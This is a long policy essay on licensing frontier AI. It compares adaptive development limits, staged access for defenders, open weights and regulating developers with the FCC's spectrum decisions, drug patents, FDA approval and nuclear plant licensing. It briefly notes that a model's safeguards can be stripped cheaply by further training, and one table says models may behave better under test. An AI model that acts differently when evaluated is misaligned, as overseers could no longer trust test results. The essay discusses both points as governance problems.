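Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study technological progress that can't be reversed. For example, people would still know how to build a chatbot after a government shut down a hosted one. In their model, a developer advances a technology, such as by training larger AI models, and privately learns about the dangers along the way. The regulator is more cautious than the developer and doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

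The rule is a fixed fee and a hard limit. After paying the fee, the developer can go further at no extra charge until it reaches the limit, where it has to stop. "Licensing the Deployment of Advanced AI" compares this to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out new products under supervision. If bad news makes the developer want to stop earlier, the more cautious regulator would want that too, so it doesn't need to interfere.

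The hard limit guards against weak optimism, where a developer is just hopeful enough to continue but a regulator who knows the same facts would stop. This is likely when disasters are rare and extreme, because each month without one makes the technology look safer. A tax that rises steadily with development may not stop such a developer, and the resulting losses can be unlimited.

In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, each unit of development gains both sides a fixed amount if the technology is beneficial and costs both a fixed amount if it is harmful. A harmful technology also does society extra damage that grows with the square of development. Suppose the fixed amounts are 1 and the extra damage is 0.1 times the square. If q is the probability that the technology is beneficial, the best limit is

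(2q − 1) / [0.1 × (1 − q)]

At a probability of 60%, the limit is 5 units and the fee is 1. Without a limit, the developer would keep going as long as it thought the probability was above 50%.

When the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with its evidence. The formula gives a limit of 13.3 if the probability rises to 70% and 2.2 if it falls to 55%. This calculation leaves out what the regulator expects to learn later, which the full solution includes. The regulator should change the limit only in response to its own evidence, so a regulator without expertise can't use the rule well. Lowering the limit also can't reverse earlier deployment. If the limit fell to 2.2, a developer already at 5 would have to stop there, but the extra 2.8 units would remain.

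These limits assume that the fee fully compensates society. If the government attached no value to the revenue, each limit would be half as high. The lower figures are the better guide for catastrophic risks, because money is poor compensation for them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested something similar to this adaptive limit, though developers would apply it to themselves. They would set common limits on their models and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text before later training (lower is better).

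Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while its o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

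### Giving defenders access first

Some systems are equally useful for attack and defence, so it matters who gets them first. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one flaw to attack. During a defensive window, only the bank has access to the AI model, so it can make repairs before an attack can begin. Liability for harm determines how hard the bank works during that time.

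Partial liability can be better than full liability. Full liability makes the bank take all the harm into account, but an attacker who expects the bank to make repairs will hurry to strike first. Suppose that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend 10 more on repairs. Expected harm would fall by 15 if the attacker didn't react, a net gain of 5, but it might fall by only 6 if the attacker hurries, a net loss of 4.

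A longer window therefore calls for liability at least as high, because the bank can do more while the attacker is shut out. In Gans's main case, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the model, so a shorter window with partial liability may be better overall if wide access is valuable. Depending on these factors, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access to it or release it at once. Better tools for finding flaws make staged access the best choice in more cases, but do not necessarily call for a longer window. The analysis covers cases where the bank's initial exposure to attack is small.

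Anthropic created such a window in 2026 with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as a real case of testing to learn about risks. But the company's explicit goal was to let defenders get ahead before other developers had similar models, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic expected that to take six to eighteen months, as the Internet Governance Project reports in *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026). The limited release began on April 7, and the public version, Fable 5, followed nine weeks later.

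A test should include people who resemble the eventual public, while a defensive window should favour organisations that can fix important software. Defenders' needs also differ. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, distinguishes "keystone" defenders from critical organisations whose security is less mature. A large software company might repair its products within weeks, but a small hospital may take months to install the repairs. Gans's analysis suggests that making the hospital fully liable after a short window could waste money.

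### Open weights

Staging works only while someone can still withdraw the system. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers keep this control best by running a model on their own computers and giving users access over the internet. Developers can then restrict how people use the model and prevent them from modifying it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both kinds of control.

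In the earlier example, leaving aside the cost of building, suppose an unsafe system would do its 100 of harm gradually. If the developer hosts the system and the regulator can stop it after a tenth of the harm, the expected value is 60 − 4 = 56. If the developer publishes the weights at once, it is 60 − 40 = 20. Published weights have advantages, including cheaper access and more independent research, but even if these raise the value of a safe system to 120, publishing at once is worth 32, still well below 56.

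Hosting the system first and publishing the weights only after it has proved safe would be worth up to 68, minus whatever is lost by waiting. Publishing the weights should therefore require its own permit, later than the one for general release. A developer that only publishes weights would have to find a company to host the model for a while or accept a stricter test.

That test has to cover modified versions of the model that others could make. The Centre for Future Generations reports that researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200 by training it further on a few harmful examples. A regulator that tested only the version the developer submitted could approve a model that others make unsafe within days.

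### Frequent updates

Aviation regulators approve design changes through amended and supplemental type certificates, which cover a modification without reviewing the whole design again. AI models change much more often. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Developers also adjust models between named releases.

The number of models is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators using such thresholds will have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

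A regulator's workload depends mostly on which updates count as major changes and so need a review. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 100 models, each updated monthly, and each review takes four people a month. Reviewing every update would require 400 reviewers, while reviewing one in twelve would require about 33.

Regulators should require a new review when a change to a model could affect the earlier safety finding, for example if the model gains new dangerous capabilities, gets access to more powerful tools, or loses a safeguard. A rule based on version numbers would be easy to avoid, because developers choose the numbers. Someone has to test an update to know whether it needs a new review, and that will usually be the developer. Random checks by a regulator with the power to suspend updates would discourage developers from describing major changes as minor.

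### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of this difficulty by regulating companies that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt startups and let the regulator concentrate on a small group of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten producers of frontier systems in the United States.

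They mainly argue that a model's properties are a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047. Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company may guard its research secrets badly, hire a saboteur, or combine several models that would each be harmless alone. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

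Under this approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in all its systems. Between reports, it would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, small companies outside the rules could cause great harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. Safeguards can be removed cheaply from published weights, so causing such harm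 might take little money.

A duty to report is also weaker than a permit. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure to the constant oversight that nuclear plants face. A licensing regime could combine their approach with permits for models, much as the FAA approves both factories and designs. A developer with good security and reliable testing would hold a company licence that let it make routine updates without approval, but it would still need separate approval for a large gain in capability or before publishing weights. If a developer was careless, the regulator could use the company licence to require review of every update until the developer's testing improved, which is a lighter penalty than shutting down a model that millions of people use.

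## Radio spectrum and drugs: rights granted before safety is settled

Allocating rights before approving systems did better in much of the worked comparison, but only because the regulator could still refuse an unsafe system after its developer had paid to build it. The FCC, the US radio regulator, has twice granted or sold radio rights before anyone had settled a safety question, with very different results. Drug companies obtain exclusive rights to new medicines years before they know whether the medicines are safe.

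### LightSquared

LightSquared planned a nationwide wireless broadband network on the L band, a set of frequencies meant for satellite phones. In 2003 and 2004 the FCC had allowed ground transmitters in that band, provided the licence holder maintained its satellite service. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2011), dated January 26, exempted LightSquared from a rule that tied the ground and satellite services together.

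GPS satellites broadcast faint signals on neighbouring frequencies. In late 2010 the GPS industry warned that LightSquared's base stations could overload GPS receivers, according to the FCC's *International Bureau Invites Comment on NTIA Letter Regarding LightSquared Conditional Waiver* (2012). The FCC therefore made the waiver conditional. LightSquared could build its network at once but could not start commercial service until it had resolved the GPS problem to the FCC's satisfaction.

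The FCC could have tested before granting the waiver, but according to Connectivity Business, it reasoned that without one the public might not benefit from these frequencies "any time soon". LightSquared also had to meet a demanding construction timetable, so it could not easily delay spending until the results came in.

*Interference Studies Lead FCC to Block LightSquared Operations* (2012), a US government account, reports that the first tests found widespread interference with GPS devices. LightSquared then offered to use only the lower 10 megahertz of its frequencies, the part farthest from GPS, and the government tested that plan in October and November 2011. On February 14, 2012, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which represents federal agencies on radio matters, told the FCC that the new plan would still disrupt GPS receivers, including some certified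 for aviation. NTIA knew of no remedy that would also leave LightSquared with a workable commercial network. The FCC kept its ban on commercial service and proposed to cancel the waiver and suspend LightSquared's older permission for ground transmitters.

LightSquared filed for bankruptcy on May 14. It said it had invested more than $4 billion in the network (Svensson, *Wireless startup LightSquared files for bankruptcy*, 2012). The finished network would have cost about $14 billion. Some of the $4 billion may have kept its value, since the company listed assets of $4.48 billion and debts of $2.29 billion (Via Satellite, *LightSquared Files for Bankruptcy Protection*, 2012). But the value of those assets depended heavily on the permission it was losing.

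The FCC did refuse, even though billions had already been spent. Other parts of government had made it easier to do so. The Defense Department and the FAA, the aviation regulator, had both complained about the interference, and in December 2011 Congress had barred the FCC from spending money to lift the waiver's conditions. LightSquared argued in a filing that changing long-established rules would "devalue a settled investment", and claimed that over 99% of GPS devices would be safe under its new plan.

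Hazlett and Skorup (2013) argue in *Tragedy of the Regulatory Commons* that the refusal was the expensive mistake, because by their estimate the new network was worth at least ten times the losses to GPS users. They argue that an error of a few inches would hardly affect a phone's map, and that the serious problem concerned between 500,000 and a million high-precision receivers. LightSquared offered up to $50 million to replace the government's receivers. It had already settled a harder interference problem with Inmarsat, a satellite company in the same band, because both companies held rights they could trade. Nobody held comparable rights on behalf of GPS users, so LightSquared had no one to make a deal with.

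That argument works well for radio licences but less well for frontier AI. A bargain needs someone who can accept payment on behalf of everyone at risk, and no one could do that for the potential victims of a biological weapon.

Another order was certainly feasible for LightSquared. The testers needed GPS receivers, a sealed chamber and a suitable signal, and they did not need a nationwide network. Roughly five months passed between the FCC's request for the second round and the published results. Whether to build during such a test depends on the chance of refusal, r, the money that a refusal would strand, S, and the value lost by waiting for the results, D. Building at once is worthwhile if

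(1 − r)D > rS

An estimate of $4 billion for S is probably too high because it includes money spent before the tests. At that value, waiting would have to cost more than $1 billion to justify building at once if the chance of refusal is 20%, and more than $4 billion if it is 50%. An AI regulator will often lack such a cheap early test because it can't test a model before it exists.

### The C-band auction

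In December 2020 the FCC began auctioning another set of frequencies, part of the C band, for 5G mobile service. The winners paid $94 billion, according to *Why Couldn't the FCC and FAA Solve Their 5G Problem?* Of this, $81 billion went to the US Treasury and $13 billion to satellite companies that had to clear the band. Verizon paid $45.45 billion and AT&T $23.41 billion (S&P Global, 2022).

The safety question concerned radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground and help it land in poor visibility. The new 5G service would use frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz, and altimeters use 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz, as ABI Research's *Verizon and AT&T Postpone C-Band 5G Rollout Again* explains. Some altimeters pick up signals from outside their band.

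After a long technical review, the FCC concluded that its rules gave altimeters adequate protection, according to the American Action Forum's *Interagency Challenges to Allocating 5G Spectrum*. But the warnings were public before bidding began. Viodi's *C-Band 5G's Threat to Aviation* (November 2020) quoted a finding that 5G devices carried aboard some kinds of aircraft posed "a significant risk of harmful interference" to altimeters. New altimeter standards were not due until October 2022.

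The FAA restricted automatic landings shortly before the carriers were due to start 5G service. Its order of December 7, 2021 applied from January 5 wherever 5G might interfere, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FAA order to avoid interfering with 5G C-Band services* (2021). Verizon and AT&T had already postponed their December launch and offered to run at lower power near airports for six months. They postponed again, and on January 18 they agreed to keep some towers near 50 airports switched off. Service began in most other places the next day. About a week later the FAA had cleared 90% of US aircraft, and on January 28 it agreed to shrink the zones around the airports, according to Mintz's *What's New in 5G* (2022).

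Nobody refused outright, and probably nobody could have. The FAA had no power over the radio licences and could only restrict aircraft, which would have stranded passengers. The FCC controlled the licences, but it had just sold them based on its own finding that they were safe. ITIF's *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023) attributes the problem to poor coordination between the two agencies, including over technical data on the altimeters.

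The carriers bore the cost of the delay, while the Treasury kept its $81 billion. If their cost of capital is 5% a year, six weeks on the $68.9 billion that Verizon and AT&T had bid comes to about $400 million, or 0.6% of the price, before counting customers lost to rivals. T-Mobile kept building its own fast 5G network largely unaffected. Aircraft owners faced the cost of modifying or replacing altimeters, a fix that S&P Global's report describes as expensive and slow but effective.

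Requiring full approval first would have been slow. The FCC would have had to delay the sale until at least late 2022 for the new standards, and then for years more while airlines refitted their fleets. It could have set temporary limits around airports before the auction instead, with a shorter delay. Bidders would have offered less for restricted licences, so the Treasury would have borne the cost, and it would have been known in advance.

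The two cases can't show whether regulators were more lenient in the C band because more money was involved ($81 billion, against $4 billion for LightSquared), since the technical problems also differed. NTIA found no remedy that would leave LightSquared a usable network, whereas modifying altimeters and limiting transmissions from a few towers was enough in the C band. For AI, the C-band dispute suggests that every agency with authority over a danger should give its view before a government sells deployment rights. A banking regulator that thinks an AI agent is unsafe for payments, for example, should say so before the auction.

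### Patents and the length of drug trials

A US patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention until 20 years after filing. To sell a drug, the owner also needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies nearly always file before they begin human trials, because otherwise a rival might patent the drug first, or the trials might make it public and so unpatentable. The exclusive right therefore comes before safety approval, and the trials use up part of the patent term.

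*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) studied whether this steers companies away from drugs that take a long time to test. It compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, took 3 years and had a private sponsor. The other enrolled patients with early-stage cancer, took 18 years because those patients lived much longer, and relied on public money.

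Their model compares the time a company can profit from a drug with the time the drug is useful. Let t be the years between patent and approval. Let δ be the share of value that survives each year of delay, allowing for interest and for the chance that a better drug comes along. If the company is no more impatient than society, the patent covers this share of the drug's useful life, measured in present value:

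1 − δ^(20 − t)

With δ at 0.95, the share is 58% for a drug that needs 3 years of trials and 10% for one that needs 18. Society also prefers drugs that arrive sooner, but as trials get longer, the company's incentive falls faster than the benefit to patients.

To test this, Budish and colleagues counted the cancer trials in a US registry from 1973 to 2011 and compared the counts with patients' survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. They used survival as a proxy for trial length, because most cancer drugs must be shown to extend patients' lives, and this takes longer when patients survive longer. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where five-year survival is about 10%, and just over 6,000 for localised cancers, where it is about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a ten-percentage-point increase in the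 survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

Early cancers might have fewer trials because they are harder to treat or because their patients are less eager for new drugs. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. These measures are surrogate endpoints, early results that predict the outcome researchers care about. For these cancers, longer survival does not mean longer trials, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Where patients die quickly, surrogate endpoints save little time, and blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely that blood cancers have more trials just because they are easier to study.

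That comparison shows that delay discourages research, but not that companies respond to delay more than they should. To test for that, Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. The data did not identify a sponsor for around half of the trials. Of the roughly 120 trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor, essentially all had public funding.

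They also estimated the harm from the delay. If survival for other cancers had improved between 1973 and 2003 as it did for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes the benefit of getting any treatment sooner, so it overstates the harm from patents. The data also cannot separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers, who would avoid slow projects under any patent law.

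### Starting the clock at approval

American law gives back some of the lost time in two ways. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 extends some drug patents by half a year for each year in trials, up to five years, provided the extension leaves no more than 14 years of protection. The FDA also grants exclusivity from the day of approval, which lasts five years for a new molecule, seven for a drug for a rare disease and, under a 2010 law, 12 for some biologic drugs, which come from living cells. The table shows the years of protection after approval if the company files its patent when trials begin and wins approval when they end.

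| Years in trials | Patent alone | Patent with extension | 12-year exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 18 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The periods run at the same time, so a company benefits from whichever is longer. The extension reduces the protection lost to long trials, and exclusivity from approval guarantees a minimum. Under some simplifying assumptions, Budish and colleagues' model implies that drugs with longer trials should get more years of protection after approval, because only very valuable drugs are worth pursuing through long trials.

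A government could repeat the patent problem with AI if it sold a ten-year deployment right that started on the day of sale. If the right were worth 100 a year, every extra year of safety testing would cost the holder 100, and developers would favour designs that pass quickly over designs that are safer but harder to verify. If the ten years began at approval, testing would only postpone the income. The holder would still need a deadline for submitting a system, or it could leave the right unused and keep rivals out. But deadlines can force a company to spend before the regulator has decided whether it can operate, as LightSquared's construction timetable did.

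The other, riskier remedy is to use surrogate endpoints. Prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, rises with the extent of prostate cancer but does not drive the disease, so a drug might lower it without helping patients live longer. Most AI safety tests have the same weakness. A regulator can measure in an afternoon how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but the result is useful only if it predicts what determined users will later get out of the model.

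### Why the FDA can say no

Drug companies spend years and large sums before the FDA decides, and it can still turn them down. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the main cost of approval is the experiments, not the decision. Much of what a drug company spends before approval therefore buys evidence about the drug, whereas LightSquared spent its billions on a network.

Drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals, and a good reputation can make those faster and more likely. LightSquared, by contrast, had only one network to protect. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so in this respect they look more like drug companies.

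Carpenter and Ezell go on to list the conditions that drug approval relies on and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to approve | A molecule, which is the same for every patient | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known developers | Firms register a drug before testing it on people | Few large developers, though cheaper training could add many small ones |
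| Tests that measure the risk | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | Harms that may be new, and models that may behave better under test |
| A view of the testing | Outside doctors and statisticians take part | Developers control access, and their records are inconsistent |
| Power to stop unapproved use | Insurers and doctors help to police the market | Large training runs are detectable, but work can move abroad |

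They consider enforcement one of the two most serious gaps, both for the tests and for the limits on development and release. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Bank supervision, another model for AI, relies on more than 60,000 examiners in the United States.

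The other gap, perhaps the more important, is the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. The FDA can estimate how often a drug will damage the liver. An AI regulator may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

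### The case for approval all the same

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Several of the conditions in the table exist for drugs partly because the law created them. Firms became visible to the FDA when they had to register experimental drugs, and they test the way the FDA wants because they need its consent. The system took most of a century to build. Before the 1938 law, the government could inspect and remove drugs only after they went on sale. Firms did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn what they need to know through lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports.

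Supporters of approval can answer that regulators may not have so much time with AI. Drug regulators learned from disasters that killed or injured people but were small enough for society to survive. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI risks may call for strict rules from the start.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about the conditions. It argues that there are few models to regulate, because dangerous capabilities require very large investments, and that developers build these models in much the same steps. Requiring approval would also give the government more information, because developers would have to disclose what they know to get permission. Modeling approval on aircraft certification would partly avoid the problem of sample sizes, because the FAA checks a design against a list of requirements instead of counting injuries among thousands of passengers. *Certified Safe*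 credits this process for the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024.

However, the list of requirements is worth checking because engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that no one yet has such a list for AI, or reliable experiments to accompany it, and calls both an urgent priority. The two sides therefore largely agree on the state of the tests, but they differ on how far a government can go before the tests improve.

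Weak safety tests do the most damage when a government grants rights before safety is settled. The evidence against LightSquared came from measurements on real GPS receivers, yet prominent defenders of the company still thought the refusal was a blunder. An AI regulator might have only a worrying test result and an argument about what it implies. If the developer already held the right to deploy, it could demand proof of harm that the regulator did not have. A government that allocates rights first should therefore set two rules in writing before anyone bids: which test results count as a failure, and that the developer must show its system is safe.

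## Nuclear plants, offshore wind and casinos: early and late safety checks compared

American nuclear regulators have tried making their full safety finding before construction and after it. They do not limit how many reactors may be licensed, so the nuclear cases are relevant only to when approval should come. Offshore wind developers and casino operators compete for a limited number of sites or licences, so their cases are also relevant to whether a government should allocate a right before or after its checks.

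### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, issued a construction permit that August without a public hearing, although its safety advisers had been noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run. Before it could operate the reactor, PRDC would still have to show that the final design gave reasonable assurance of public safety.

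Three labour unions asked the Commission to withdraw the permit. After long hearings, the Commission upheld it in 1959. The Commission had reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run safely at that site, but admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactivity. An appeals court set the permit aside, ruling that the Commission needed the same firm safety finding before construction as before operation.

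The U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit in June 1961, by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied partly on the wording of the Commission's rules, which let an applicant supply some technical information later. Brennan also thought the rules made sense for a fast-changing technology, since engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked impossible to solve at the start.

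The unions feared that the Commission would approve a finished reactor to avoid wasting the money spent on it. Brennan replied that PRDC was building at its own risk, and that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment when it ruled on operation. Industry witnesses had raised the opposite concern in 1954, when they told Congress that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged.

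Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, argued in dissent that the law required the full safety finding before construction. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because the company wants to salvage its investment and no agency wants to be responsible for a costly, useless plant.

Momentum can arise even if the regulator ignores the money already spent. Suppose a reactor costs 80 to build, would be worth 100 once built, and has an expected harm of 50. Refusing it before construction gives up a net value of 20 to avoid a harm of 50, so the regulator should refuse. Refusing it after construction gives up the full 100 to avoid the same harm, so approval looks better, although the reactor is no safer. Forbidding the regulator to consider past spending does not solve this, because the 100 is future value. The regulator also needs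 a safety standard that excludes the value of the electricity.

The Commission eventually let PRDC run the reactor, known as Fermi 1. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and part of the fuel melted, without a dangerous release outside the plant. The accident suggests that the advisers had reason to be cautious in 1956, though it doesn't prove that momentum influenced the Commission.

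### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) ordered the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1967. The plant was originally estimated to cost $65 million and ended up costing nearly $5.5 billion, according to the Long Island Power Authority, the state body that later took it over. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that LILCO finished building it in 1984, ten years late. State and local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan, arguing that people could not leave Long Island safely during an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to issue an operating licence without their approval.

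LILCO's construction permit, issued in 1973, could not have settled this dispute, because the NRC did not make off-site emergency plans a condition of operation until 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A late check lets a regulator use what it has learned during construction, but by then a refusal is very expensive.

Later events partly support Douglas. In October 1987 the NRC dropped its rule that state and local governments had to take part in evacuation planning. It granted Shoreham a commercial operating licence on April 21, 1989, according to *Best of the Nuclear Power Boondoggles*, a paper by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear campaign group. But New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, had negotiated a deal with LILCO to close the plant, and it shut permanently that June, having never operated above 5% of full power. Richard Kessel, a former chairman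 of the power authority, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have run commercially without the deal.

The federal safety regulator approved the finished plant, but the state stopped it. As in the C-band dispute, another authority's objection took effect only after companies had spent the money.

### Moving the safety finding forward

In 1989 the NRC created an alternative to the two-step process, the combined licence, which gives a company permission to build and operate a plant in one decision. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that the application must contain essentially the same information that the older process required for an operating licence. The licence lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out during construction, and the results that count as a pass.

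The NRC must still confirm those results before the plant can operate. But an opponent can get a hearing at that stage only by showing that the plant has not met, or will not meet, the listed criteria. The combined licence is thus a bundled permit with a final check that covers only criteria the regulator set before construction.

A company can settle some questions even earlier. An early site permit approves a location before anyone has chosen a reactor. The permit covers emergency planning, so it would have raised Shoreham's evacuation problem before LILCO started building. A design certification approves a standard reactor for use at many sites. An application for a combined licence can rely on both, and the NRC does not reconsider the issues they settled. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified, or if public safety requires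 the change.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) reported that the NRC expected a combined licence for a new design to take three to four years, compared with six to seven for both steps of the older process. The comparison overstates the time saved, because a company using the older process usually seeks its operating licence while it builds the plant.

### Ten years at Vogtle

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to go through the whole combined process. They were licensed in February 2012, with 875 required checks for Unit 3 alone, according to *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, who managed the checks. More than ten years later, Unit 3's owner reported that it had completed them all. The NRC authorised operation about a week after that (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*). The early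 safety finding had eliminated the long wait at the end, as the reform intended.

Much of the regulatory work moved into the construction period instead. By August 2023 the NRC had handled 195 requests to amend the two units' licences, or about one every three weeks. The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 in 2016. Reviews became faster after managers set a target of 180 days. Some requests had almost no bearing on safety, such as edits to a bibliography that the design certification had frozen with the rest of a document. The owner and the NRC also deleted or merged checks until 398 remained for Unit 3.

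The licence needed these amendments because it described a detailed design that kept changing. Jigar Shah, then head of the US Energy Department's loans office, concluded that companies should finish the design before starting construction, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*.

Two reactors of the same design at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina also had combined licences. Their owners abandoned them in 2017, after spending about $9 billion, because costs had risen and the main contractor had gone bankrupt. An early safety approval protects a company against a late refusal, but the company can still lose its money in other ways.

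### New reactors and the return of two steps

The NRC still offers both processes. Its new rules for advanced reactors (Part 53) are voluntary, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists separate construction and operating licences, combined licences, early site permits and design certifications among the options.

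Developers of several recent projects have chosen the two-step process. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant with four reactors planned for a Dow chemical site in Texas. Dow will need a separate operating licence, and its partner X-energy is still finalising the reactor design, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. Dow has not yet decided whether to build. If it does, it will take the same risk as PRDC, although the NRC has already reviewed the site and the preliminary design.

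The government is also trying to make decisions faster. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on licences for new reactors within 18 months, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. In July 2026 the agency proposed limiting its power to require design changes during construction and letting companies make some changes without special permission. It cited the experience at Vogtle, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency hopes to complete these rules around the end of the year or early in 2027.

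Deadlines help developers plan, but they don't give reviewers more expertise. An NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. A rule published in November would also narrow what the reactor safety committee that was noncommittal about PRDC's reactor reviews. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that its reviews would not cover off-site emergency planning, the issue that held up Shoreham. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

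### American seabed leases

The United States sells the rights to an offshore wind site before it approves a wind farm there. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management auctions leases in federal waters. A lease gives its holder the exclusive right to survey the site and submit a construction plan, but not the right to build. The full environmental review comes after the holder submits a plan.

The interval can be long. The developer of Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, won its lease in January 2015, received federal approval in May 2021 and delivered its first power in January 2024. It paid only about $150,000 for the lease. Nobody bid for the neighbouring areas in the same auction, yet in December 2018 three companies paid $135 million each for leases there, because bidders had become much more optimistic about what they could build and sell.

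In February 2022, six offshore wind leases off New York and New Jersey sold for a total of $4.37 billion. If the money costs developers 8% a year and approval takes six years, the financing cost alone is about $2.6 billion. Bidders who expect the delay will offer less, so the Treasury bears part of that cost, but developers bear the cost of any delay they didn't expect.

### Dutch tenders

The Dutch government does much of this work before it chooses a developer. It selects a site, pays for studies of the wind and seabed, assesses the environmental effects and sets the conditions for building. The national grid operator provides the connection to shore. Developers then compete for the site, and the winner receives both the site and the permit to build and operate.

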